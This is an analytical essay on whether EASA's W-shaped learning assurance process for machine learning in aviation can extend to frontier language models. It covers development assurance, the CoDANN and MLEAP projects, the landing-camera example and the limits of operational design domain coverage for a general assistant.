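# Whether EASA's W-shaped learning assurance process scales to frontier model development

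## How aviation assures software, and how frontier models are made

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies the design of civil aircraft and their equipment for the European Union. For conventional software it relies on development assurance, which engineers usually draw as a V, with requirements running down the left side and verification running up the right. This process suits machine learning poorly because training produces behaviour that nobody specified line by line. Since 2021, EASA has therefore published a series of concept papers proposing a W-shaped process, which adds a second V for data and learning.

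The use cases in EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) are mostly systems with a single task, such as guiding a landing by camera, scheduling corrosion inspections or spotting debris on a runway. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability, and their developers build them differently and at a much larger scale. A supplier that wants to put a language model behind a pilot's display needs to know whether the W-shaped process can cover such models, as does anyone who holds up aviation as an example for regulating AI generally. EASA has placed large language models within the scope of its AI roadmap, but Issue 02 covers only a narrower set of machine-learning techniques.

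### From requirement to line of code

In its equipment rules for large aeroplanes, which open with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA defines development assurance as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. An error here is a mistake that somebody made, and it can cause a failure, meaning that a part can no longer do its job.

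The low-fuel alert in the same rules is a small example. EASA requires the aeroplane to have a cockpit alert for when a tank that should not run dry in flight holds only enough fuel for 30 more minutes. The manufacturer turns this into requirements on the fuel indication system, which must measure the usable fuel, work out the 30-minute threshold for cruising flight, warn the crew, and keep the warning working after any single failure of the gauges. The system's designers assign some of these requirements to a software "item", meaning an element with bounded, well-defined interfaces. Its programmers refine their share until it is specific enough to code, for instance "compare this quantity with this threshold and set this flag".

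The bottom of the V is a line of code. Verification then goes back up, one level at a time. The team tests the comparison just above and just below the threshold, then the whole item on its target computer, then the system with its fuel probes, then the aeroplane. Engineers also have to validate the requirements, because code can meet its requirement exactly and still use the wrong threshold.

Traceability connects the two sides of the V by linking every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and every line of code back to a requirement. A line that traces to no requirement adds behavior nobody asked for, so the team must remove it or account for it. Engineers look for such lines with structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the requirement-based tests run. Code that no test reaches is a sign that a test or requirement is missing, or that the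 code is left over.

Most of this practice follows two standards. EUROCAE's *ED-79B* (2023), which the engineering society SAE publishes as ARP4754B, covers the development of aircraft and their systems, the upper part of the V. ED-12C, which the American body RTCA publishes as DO-178C, covers the software. It consists of objectives, activities that satisfy them and descriptions of the evidence. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the agency's guidance on using ED-12C, the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) should satisfy every objective for the level of its software. The standard is one accepted means of compliance, and an applicant may propose another if it gives equivalent safety. Supplements have already extended ED-12C to new techniques, including formal methods, object-oriented programming and model-based development, but in all of those cases people wrote the requirements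 first.

### Severity sets the rigour

How much of this work a manufacturer must do depends on what could go wrong. Early in a design, engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aeroplane were lost or malfunctioned. They sort the results, called failure conditions, into five classes, each with a permitted probability and a default software level.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Default software level |
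|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
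| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The letters are a starting point, because a manufacturer can claim credit for the system's architecture, for example where independently developed items back each other up. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

The 10⁻⁹ has a rougher origin than its precision suggests. As EASA tells it, historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, which gave all system failures together a budget of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Nobody can check such a total without analysing every system on the aeroplane at once. The rule-makers therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's own word, about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions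 and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the corresponding guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), includes the same target and warns that meeting numerical targets gives a design some, but not necessarily all, of the evidence it needs.

Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a valve or a relay from service records. Software fails when an input meets a mistake from development, not because it wears out, and testing cannot measure a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a team would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous running. EASA's related reason for turning to development assurance is that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible,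 because nobody can determine all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

Aviation therefore relies on a rigorous process instead of a measured failure rate. Level A has more objectives and more independent checking than level D, but no calculation leads from those objectives to a rate of 10⁻⁹. Confidence in the software rests on engineering judgement, and on requirements, code and tests linked so closely that several people would have to miss a serious mistake for it to remain. Relying on the process is only as justified as the reasons for thinking it catches the errors that matter.

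### Where learning breaks the chain

Suppose a manufacturer replaced the fuel calculation with a neural network that estimates the quantity from raw sensor readings. The 30-minute requirement would still apply, and EASA keeps a requirements-based approach at system level for such products. Below system level, that approach is harder to apply. A neural network is a long, fixed series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by, its weights, come from an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the average error on a set of examples. No requirement explains why one weight is 0.31 and not 0.29. Reading the source code helps little, because the same short program would run just as correctly with any other weights.

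Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argued in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that the problem starts one step earlier, because in applications that need neural networks, engineers typically cannot turn the requirements into low-level ones at all. This seems right, and it is close to being the reason for using a network, because a team that could write down, pixel by pixel, what makes a runway look like a runway could program the recognition directly. Aravantinos and Diehl did not give up on traceability, and looked for neural equivalents of code and low-level requirements that engineers could connect with trace links. Such links can record where a network came from, but they do not explain why a weight has the value it does.

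Structural coverage fares worse. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Their admission is more telling because they work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in getting machine learning approved. They also caution against overstating the problem, since a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and similar inputs give consistent results. In one of their examples, a Collins function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a compact network replaces a slow conventional algorithm. Engineers can compare that network with the algorithm, but they have no such reference for most of what people ask of a frontier model.

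EASA's response is "learning assurance". Its definition keeps almost all the wording of development assurance, but replaces errors in requirements, design and implementation with errors in a data-driven learning process. It also adds two properties: generalisation, meaning adequate performance on data the model has not seen, and robustness. In effect, assurance depends less on traceable code and more on the training data and how the model learned from it.

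### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network too, and optimisers set its weights in much the same way. But its training has several stages, each with its own data and measure of success. Leading developers follow the outline below, as far as their publications show, though the details vary and teams repeat and interleave the stages.

A team begins by building a corpus. It gathers text from web crawls, code repositories, books and scientific papers, filters out spam and low-quality pages, removes duplicates and decides how much of each kind of text to keep. Many teams also add text that other models wrote. Software then splits the text into tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word.

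In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in this corpus. The optimiser lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The resulting base model continues text plausibly. It has also acquired grammar, facts, programming skill and much else that nobody listed beforehand.

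Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a far smaller set of demonstrations, each pairing a request with a good response. People write some of the demonstrations, and models generate others, which people or programs then filter. After this stage, the model answers questions that the base model might only have continued.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Raters compare pairs of answers. The team then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that σ(r(a) − r(b)) matches the probability that raters prefer answer a to answer b, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then generates answers, and the optimiser adjusts the model to raise their expected score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

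Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning replaces the learned preference with a check. The model attempts a mathematics problem, a programming task or a longer task that uses tools. A program compares the answer with a known one or runs the tests, or another model grades the attempt. The optimiser then makes successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

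Users interact with a product built around the model. The developer, or a business that builds on its model, supplies standing instructions. Filters may screen inputs and outputs. The model can call tools such as a search engine, a code runner or a company's database, and many products save notes from one session and feed them into the next. The product's behaviour can change with each new tool or stored note, even if the model's weights stay fixed.

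DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer published an unusually full technical report in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set by training) and uses about 37 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on about 1.5 million examples. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Makers of the strongest closed models mostly don't publish such figures. The documented scale is therefore on the order of a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens or more, and the largest models of late 2026 may well exceed it.

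These stages do not fit neatly into EASA's categories of machine learning. Issue 02 distinguishes supervised learning, which uses labelled data; unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data; and reinforcement learning, in which a system practises in an environment and receives rewards. Pretraining shares features with the first two, because the next token serves as the right answer for each prediction without anyone having to label the data. Issue 02 covers supervised learning in the most depth, offers a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. EASA (2026) addressed reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, released for comment in June. Until then, the guidance did not cover two of the four training stages of a frontier model.

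### Three senses of "scales"

The question of whether the W "scales" to such models can be about whether anyone has the resources to do the work, whether the W's objectives can be stated at all for such a model, or whether meeting them would justify confidence. The answers can differ for the same objective.

The most familiar of these is the amount of work required. At 250 words a minute, reading DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus once would take about 400,000 working years. Developers already use models to filter data and grade outputs, but in aviation an automated checking tool may itself need qualification. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) held that a tool may need no qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If a safety-related activity relies on outputs that are not verified in this way, the applicant should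 qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A model that screens trillions of tokens would therefore seem to need qualification wherever the safety case relies on its screening.

The same paper calls for assurance effort in proportion to the risk and to how far people rely on the system, so the effort required also depends on the use. A model that drafts a summary for an engineer to check needs much less assurance than one that advises a crew in flight. Some objectives may be out of reach for now regardless of effort, as EASA concedes in Issue 02 that current technology may not yet meet all of them.

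Many learning assurance objectives presuppose a defined function, a declared range of operating conditions and a data set that someone can compare with that range. "Complete" training data has a meaning for a network that detects runways in camera images, but it is hard to say what the data would have to cover for a model that will answer any question. More money does not help when an objective cannot be stated. Restricting the model to a narrow use might make "complete" meaningful again, but the objective would then apply only to that use and not to the general model.

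Satisfying an objective may not justify confidence in the system. Structural coverage, for example, is easy to define for a neural network, but a single test is enough to achieve it, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about errors from the result. Assurance of conventional software can rely on process instead of measurement because each step has a known way of exposing mistakes. The objectives in the W-shaped process must be shown to do the same. EASA does not yet consider this settled even for small networks, and for now it keeps machine learning out of the items with the highest assurance levels.

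## The W-shaped process, step by step

The W came out of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. The project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing aid as its example. It outlined the W, but dealt mostly with whether a trained network generalises and much less with the computers that would run it. A follow-up project, from July 2020 to May 2021, covered those computers, explainability and safety assessment, using a network that detects other aircraft as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the partners had investigated every step of the W by the end of the second project.

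EASA drafted its own guidance alongside this work. Concept Paper Issue 01 (December 2021) covers systems that assist a person. Issue 02 refines that guidance and extends it to systems that work with a person as part of a team.

CoDANN's reasoning applies to supervised learning, which Cima and colleagues define as approximating a function f that is too complex to program. The training data are pairs (x, f(x) + δₓ), where x is an input and δₓ is a small error from measurement or labelling. For a landing camera, f(x) is the pixel positions of the runway's corners, which a person can mark. A request to draft a letter, by contrast, has many acceptable answers, so there is no single f(x) to compare them with.

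### The sequence of objectives

EASA's Issue 02 has 46 numbered objectives from planning to final verification, and 42 of them belong to the eight steps below. The steps follow the order of the W, but EASA expects developers to repeat parts of it many times.

| Step and objectives | What goes in | What comes out | What sends the developer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain (DA-02 to DA-07) | System requirements and concept of operations | Validated requirements, including those for data quality | Reviewers find gaps, or later results show that the domain is too wide |
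| Data management (DM-01 to DM-07) | Requirements and declared operating ranges | Separate training, validation and test sets | Data miss a quality requirement or leave some conditions thinly covered |
| Learning process management (LM-01 to LM-04) | Requirements and data sets | Model design, training requirements and generalisation bounds | A choice made here conflicts with the safety assessment |
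| Training (LM-05 to LM-07) | Training and validation sets | Trained model and training records | The model falls short on the validation set |
| Learning process verification (LM-08 to LM-15) | Trained model and test set | Test results and a final model description | The model fails a test |
| Model implementation (IMP-01 to IMP-05) | Model description and limits of the target computer | Inference model, the version that will run in service | A conversion changes the model's behaviour |
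| Inference model verification and integration (IMP-06 to IMP-11) | Inference model and test set | Evidence from the target computer, with its sensors | Performance drops on the target computer |
| Verification of verification (DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12) | All the earlier evidence | Confirmation that the checks are complete | A requirement or part of the operating range lacks a test |

The other four objectives connect these steps to the conventional process. DA-01 requires a plan, and DA-10 requires a final check that the integrated system meets every requirement. DA-08 and DA-09 cover "derived" requirements, which arise during development and may not trace to a higher-level requirement, such as how much sensor noise the model must tolerate. The applicant has to validate them and pass them to the safety assessment, because a choice that looks purely technical to a machine-learning engineer may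 affect the aircraft's safety.

### Requirements and data for a landing camera

In Issue 02, EASA applies these objectives to Daedalean's landing system. The system serves small aircraft landing on hard runways by day in good visibility, and its only external sensor is a camera on the nose. The pilot selects a runway, and during the final descent the display shows how far the aircraft is from the intended glide path. The neural network performs only two of the 22 functions in EASA's breakdown. It finds the runway in an image and works out the runway's geometry from a cropped image. Conventional components do everything else, including calculating the aircraft's position, smoothing it over successive frames and determining whether to show it.

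In the requirements step, engineers first write down the functional, safety, security and interface requirements that the wider system places on the part containing the network (DA-02). Under DA-03, they define that part's operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions in which it has to work. Here the input is a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, and the ODD covers altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus the brightness and contrast of the image. Engineers add requirements for data quality and processing under DA-04 and DA-05, and describe a preliminary architecture under DA-06. Under DA-07, the applicant validates all of this, with experts reviewing whether the ODD is correct and complete.

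The developer may also narrow the ODD to conditions in which the model performs well enough. If the network performs poorly in haze, for example, the developer can exclude haze from the ODD instead of improving the network. This is legitimate if the system can detect when it has left the declared conditions.

Daedalean's example is weakest at this step. EASA acknowledges that the projects did not explicitly capture the complete requirements, although doing so would be central to a real assessment. The example therefore shows how to build and test a runway network in more detail than how to derive its requirements.

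In data management, the team collects images that match the ODD (DM-01), and annotators mark the runway's four corners in each (DM-02). Reviewers check the marks by hand and by statistical sampling. Preparing the images (DM-03 and DM-04) includes converting them to a standard colour format, and the team records every change so that others can reproduce it. DM-05 does not apply because it concerns hand-designed input features, and this type of network learns its own.

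DM-06 requires three separate data sets. The training set is used to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between candidate models, and the test set only for verification. Daedalean took account of runways and landings when it divided the images, so that the validation and test sets included runways the network had not trained on. A random split of single frames would have put nearly identical pictures from the same approach in more than one set. A separate group created the test set, and nobody annotated it until the test phase.

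Under DM-07, engineers then check whether the data are good enough. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the images in each box. The eight parameters above, with ten ranges each, would give 10⁸ boxes, most of them empty in any data set of practical size, so engineers have to use coarser ranges or judge which combinations matter. To check that the data are representative, they can build a "discriminator", a function that should assign a high probability to data from the intended distribution and a low one to anything else.

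### Learning and its verification

Before training, the developer describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and sets requirements for the training (LM-02). These cover the cost function and its link to the performance metrics, the weight initialisation method, acceptable levels of robustness and the expected results on each data set. LM-04 requires quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how far performance may differ between development and operation. EASA expects this to be harder for unsupervised learning, which is one reason it initially limits such models to assurance level D.

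LM-03 concerns the training environment. The applicant has to document how much "credit" it takes, meaning how far its safety argument relies on the training software and hardware having worked correctly, and qualify them accordingly. Daedalean trained its network with the open-source library TensorFlow on a cluster of Nvidia processors and took minimal credit, because it planned to verify the finished model instead. A frontier developer would probably want to do the same, since qualifying the software for a training run across thousands of processors would be a huge task. But taking less credit for training makes the developer's case depend more on tests of the finished model.

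During training, engineers record the learning curves and validation results (LM-05) and any later compression of the model that could affect its behaviour (LM-06). Under LM-07, they balance bias against variance and show that the training process is reproducible. A model with high bias is too simple to capture the pattern, while one with high variance changes too much when its training data change. Daedalean retrained its network several times on altered versions of the data to show that performance stayed similar. Retraining a runway detector is cheap, but to do the same, a frontier developer would have to repeat the most expensive part of its work.

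Learning process verification introduces the test set. The developer checks bias and variance against the requirements (LM-08), measures performance on the test set (LM-09) and tests the model against its requirements (LM-10). For the landing system, those requirements limit the distribution of errors over sequences of frames, which suits a pilot who follows continuous guidance rather than a single image. Another analysis traces how an error in the detected corners becomes an error in the aircraft's estimated position. Engineers also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, to check whether the network relies on something irrelevant, such as an object beside the runway.

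EASA separates several properties that might all be called reliability. LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithm, for instance when some training labels are wrong. LM-12 covers the stability of the trained model under ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise. LM-13 covers the model's robustness in adverse conditions, including fog, inputs from outside the ODD and inputs designed to mislead the model. The developer also checks the promised bounds against the test set (LM-14) and writes the final model description (LM-15).

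If the model falls short, the developer returns to the data or the training settings. This can invalidate the test set, because it no longer measures performance on unseen data once engineers have used its results to change the model. Cima and colleagues allow a developer to try several models on the test set, but only under careful control. They also correct a misleading passage in the original CoDANN report by explaining that the ordinary cycle of training and tuning belongs to the previous step and must not involve the test set.

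### From the trained model to the aircraft

The trained model still has to run on the aircraft's computer. Engineers set requirements for memory, speed and acceptable differences in output (IMP-01), validate them together with the model description (IMP-02) and report any derived requirements to the safety assessment (IMP-03). They identify every conversion and check its effect on behaviour (IMP-04). Any optimisation that changes what the model does goes back to the learning steps. The resulting software and hardware then go through conventional development assurance (IMP-05), although EASA concedes that graphics processors need guidance that does not yet exist. Daedalean's test flights used uncertified graphics processors because the project was short of time.

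Next, the developer verifies that conversion has preserved the model's properties (IMP-06) and assesses differences between the training and target platforms (IMP-07). It then repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the inference model (IMP-08 to IMP-10). Finally, it tests the integrated part against its requirements, first on the target computer and then with the sensors connected (IMP-11). Daedalean planned to do most of its verification directly on the inference model, so that less would depend on the conversion tools.

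The W ends with "verification of verification", in which the developer reviews its earlier checks. Under DM-08, the developer asks again whether it defined the right ODD and whether the test data cover that ODD. LM-16 and IMP-12 require confirmation that the tests of the trained model and of the integrated part are complete, with performance results for every pair of ODD parameters. Testing pairs keeps the work practical, because eight parameters form 28 pairs, and with ten ranges per parameter there are 2,800 combinations to cover instead of 10⁸. But it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a steep approach and a wet runway.

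EASA considers that the landing system can fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability, and so needs no additional layer of protection. This is a forecast, because requirements are missing and the hardware is not certified. EASA also assumes that the system could contribute to failures up to "hazardous", which suggests level B. EASA does not yet accept machine learning at that level, so even the example used to demonstrate the W-shaped process might need a less critical role, or a wider system that justifies a lower level.

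The design includes a safeguard that makes testing easier. The system turns off its output when an image looks unlike the training data or when its own uncertainty estimate is high, and the pilot lands without it. A narrow assistant can shut off like this because its limits are explicit and the pilot has another way to land.

### What MLEAP found to be practicable

EASA left several means of compliance unfinished in Issue 02 and relied partly on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year EU-funded project, to supply them. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project and delivered their final report in May 2024. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe trials on three aviation tasks. The first was to transcribe air traffic controllers' speech with at most 10% of words wrong, despite noise and different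 accents. The second was to detect dents and lightning damage on aircraft with 95% accuracy. In the third, neural networks replaced the large lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

The team reviewed more than 80 sources on data completeness and representativeness and identified more than fifteen factors that affect their assessment. It then tried the most promising methods on small data sets, larger public ones and finally the aviation tasks. None measured either property directly, and their results all needed rigorous expert analysis. This is partly a fundamental problem, because estimating what is missing requires knowing the full range of what could occur. The two aims also conflict, because a model needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them, but adding these makes the data less representative of normal operations. The team looked to the ODD to set the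 balance.

The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but experiments on numerical representations of speech "did not yield helpful results". Galibert and colleagues concluded that classification systems were reasonably well covered and transcription much less so. Transcription is the closest of the three tasks to what a language model does, because it produces text of varying length rather than a label or a manoeuvre. The tools therefore supported the W's data objectives least on the task most like a frontier model's.

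Generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Two methods of correcting imbalances in the ACAS Xu data did not clearly improve generalisation. The team also warned that an average such as 95% accuracy does not show how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. An inspector could not tell from that figure whether most of the missed damage was of one dangerous kind.

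For stability and robustness, the results were more encouraging, and the team judged EASA's requirements workable with a combination of methods:

- Statistical testing samples many inputs and suits measurements of stability, bias and variance, but no sample can exhaust the possible images or recordings.
- Formal methods prove a property for every input in a region, for example that small changes to an image cannot move the output beyond a set limit. In most cases they work only around particular inputs, and they scale poorly to large models.
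- Empirical methods include field trials, benchmarks and people judging outputs for which nobody can list all the right answers in advance. They are practical, but provide less confidence, and the team suggested considering them for applications of low criticality.

Frontier developers rely heavily on benchmarks and on human or automated graders because these can handle open-ended answers. According to MLEAP, such evidence might support a low-criticality use in aviation but could not replace the stronger methods for more critical uses.

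The team combined its findings in a six-step development pipeline. It starts with the data, then moves to model design, training and evaluation. Developers return to the data if the model misses its targets, and to the design if performance drops sharply on the target system. If system requirements change after deployment, they repeat the checks. Like CoDANN, the pipeline is for supervised models trained before they enter service. The team thought others could extend it to models that keep learning, but did not do so.

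### Legal and standards position at the end of 2026

The concept papers are not binding. Issue 02 offers "usable objectives" that are not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The papers can still become binding in particular certification projects, because EASA already applies the first two through special conditions, which are additional requirements for a product with features that the existing rules do not cover.

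EASA is preparing binding rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

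EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August, and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Besides reinforcement learning, it covers symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters, describes a process that is still W-shaped but now covers managing scenarios and knowledge bases as well as data. According to the essay, EASA includes large language models but restricts the scope to systems built for specific jobs, and considers artificial general intelligence impossible for anyone to certify at present. If so, a frontier model could enter the process only as a component with a defined task.

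The matching industry standard is also unfinished. A joint EUROCAE and SAE working group is writing it as ED-324/ARP6983, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and EASA expects to draw on the group's work to complete its means of compliance. Until the standard is ready, applicants have no counterpart to ED-12C for machine learning and must settle their methods with EASA project by project.

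## Intended function and operational design domain

An applicant must begin by stating what the system is for and the conditions in which it will work, whatever methods it agrees with EASA. EASA suggests in its conference paper on AI that aviation authorities ask for both before discussing detailed routes to approval, and that they also ask what the system should not be used for. A frontier model's developer would struggle to answer these questions, which the developer of a landing aid can answer fairly briefly. This is the most basic reason to doubt that the W-shaped process can cover a frontier model.

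### Function and domain

A system's intended function is the job its users rely on it to do. Under Issue 02, the applicant first lists the goals and high-level tasks that people will use the system for (CO-02) and describes how they will operate it (CO-04). The applicant then splits the system's functions into smaller ones until each belongs to a particular component (CO-06). In Daedalean's landing aid, finding the runway in an image is one function within the larger job of guiding the pilot.

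The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole system has to operate. The operational design domain (ODD) refines those conditions for the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for the bounded group of hardware and software items that contains the model. Both include time of day and weather, but engineers add image contrast and blur from vibration to the ODD because these matter only to the constituent.

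If the developer narrows the ODD to exclude conditions that the OD still includes, the rest of the system must handle those conditions without the network. EASA also occasionally allows a range in the ODD to be wider than in the OD, where designing for the extra conditions improves the model's performance. One range may depend on another. For example, the range of plausible altitudes narrows as the aircraft nears the runway.

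Function and domain can change independently. A network that detects birds through the same camera could share the runway network's ODD, while a night version of the runway network would keep the function but need a new ODD. The ODD specifies the conditions in which the model is expected to work, but it doesn't define correct performance.

Developers get little help in writing these definitions. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) proposed a tabular language for the OD and ODD and tried it on pyCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. Their ODD was more detailed than others written for the same use. So the ODD depends partly on who writes it and how, even for a well-studied function.

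### A declared range in place of a traced line

An engineer cannot trace a neural network's output back to a requirement, so EASA needs a substitute. According to mefby, EASA describes the operational domain (OD) and operational design domain (ODD) in Proposed Issue 03 as a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant now argues that the input lies inside the declared range, instead of arguing that the output follows from a requirement.

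That argument works only if tests covered the relevant part of the range and the model did well there. It also assumes that inputs with the same parameter values are alike in everything else that affects the model. This assumption is the fragile one, because the parameters only summarise the input. For example, two images can have the same altitude, glide slope and weather category but show very different ground.

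EASA's glossary defines an outlier as data outside the range of at least one parameter. Ordinary software can catch an outlier by comparing a measured value with a limit. A novelty is inside every declared range, but would be outside the ODD if engineers had described the conditions properly with at least one more parameter. For example, if nobody declared ground cover as a parameter and the training images contained no snow, an approach over snow in clear weather would be a novelty, and a check on the declared parameters would not detect it.

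Data can also be out of distribution, meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data, even when they are within the declared ranges. If dusk landings made up 2% of the training images but make up 40% of winter traffic at a northern airfield, the average error may rise even though every landing is within range. EASA therefore includes the distribution of each parameter in the ODD as well as its limits.

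The operational design domain (ODD) never fully describes operating conditions, even for a camera. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. This is acceptable for a runway detector because a few physical parameters account for much of what makes a runway hard to see. The ODD can substitute for traceability roughly to the extent that its parameters are linked to the model's errors.

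### What the ODD makes countable

Once engineers have divided each parameter into ranges, they can count the combinations their tests must cover. With 20 parameters of five ranges each, there are 190 pairs of parameters (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and each pair has 25 combinations of ranges, for a total of 4,750. Each test covers 190 of these, so a well-chosen set could be much smaller than 4,750 tests. Covering every set of three parameters would mean covering 142,500 combinations. Testing every combination of all 20 parameters would require 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, tests, which would take about three million years at one test per second.

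Pairs are enough for the performance results under LM-16, but EASA expects the stability tests to cover the whole ODD. Under DM-08, the test data must also cover the ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA does not specify that level.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpreted the demand strictly, as at least one test in every relevant combination. They applied this reading to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its ODD has only five variables: the altitude gap, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous advice.

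| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables, divided into ranges | 55,296,000 |
| Previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed each reduced to one range | 192,000 |
| Encounters that cannot become dangerous removed | 76,416 |
| Remaining combinations covered by existing simulations | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The team removed encounters that could not lead to a near miss, defined as coming within 100 feet. If the aircraft can close the gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, then with τ seconds left a near miss is possible only if the gap is at most 100 + 53.3τ feet, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500. With ten seconds left, that is about 633 feet. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart.

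This is a sound way to shrink the problem, but it accounts for less of the reduction than holding two variables fixed, which removed 99.7% of the original combinations. One of the two was the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was fixed because that aircraft flies level in all the team's scenarios. Real traffic climbs and descends, so fixing these variables partly narrows the ODD instead of covering it.

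The data behind the 2.62% came from earlier simulations not designed for coverage. Their 1.97 million rows fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, and more than two-thirds of those were encounters that the team later excluded. A large data set can leave most of a small ODD uncovered. Coverage also establishes little about correctness because, as Stefani and colleagues stress, a combination counts as covered after one scenario, whether or not the model gave good advice in it.

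Testing pairs of values would take far less work here, with 19,280 pair-cells for all five variables, but it could miss a collision course. Suppose one aircraft is flying level and another, 500 feet below it, is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute with ten seconds to go. The climbing aircraft will arrive at exactly the other's altitude. Only the three values together put it on course to collide. Each pair of them also occurs in harmless encounters, so the tests could cover every pair without including this case.

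### An ODD for a general assistant

A developer could try to describe a general assistant in the same way. The obvious parameters are below, with ranges chosen for illustration.

| Parameter | Possible ranges | What the ranges miss |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 languages | Dialect, slang and switching between languages |
| Topic | 50 subjects | How hard the question is, and what the answer could be used for |
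| Length | 5 bands | Whether one short word changes the meaning |
| Tools | 10 tools, each on or off | What the model does with a tool, and to whom |
| User intent | Benign, careless or malicious | The intent itself, which the system cannot observe |

This gives 20 × 50 × 5 × 2¹⁰ × 3, or about 15 million combinations, fewer than the collision avoidance system started with. The main obstacle is that requests within a single combination have almost nothing in common, not that there are too many combinations.

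The ODD puts "What is 17 × 24?" and "Prove Fermat's last theorem" in the same place, because both are short mathematical requests in English that need no tools. A correct answer to the first is almost no evidence that the model can prove the second, which took mathematicians more than three centuries. The developer could add difficulty as a parameter, but somebody would have to estimate it before the model answers. If another model makes that estimate, the safety case has to account for its mistakes.

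Harm is also hard to capture. A nurse and a poisoner might type the same question about the dangerous dose of a painkiller, and the system may not have the context to tell them apart. Similarly, the developer can record that an email tool is switched on, but the danger depends on what the model sends and to whom.

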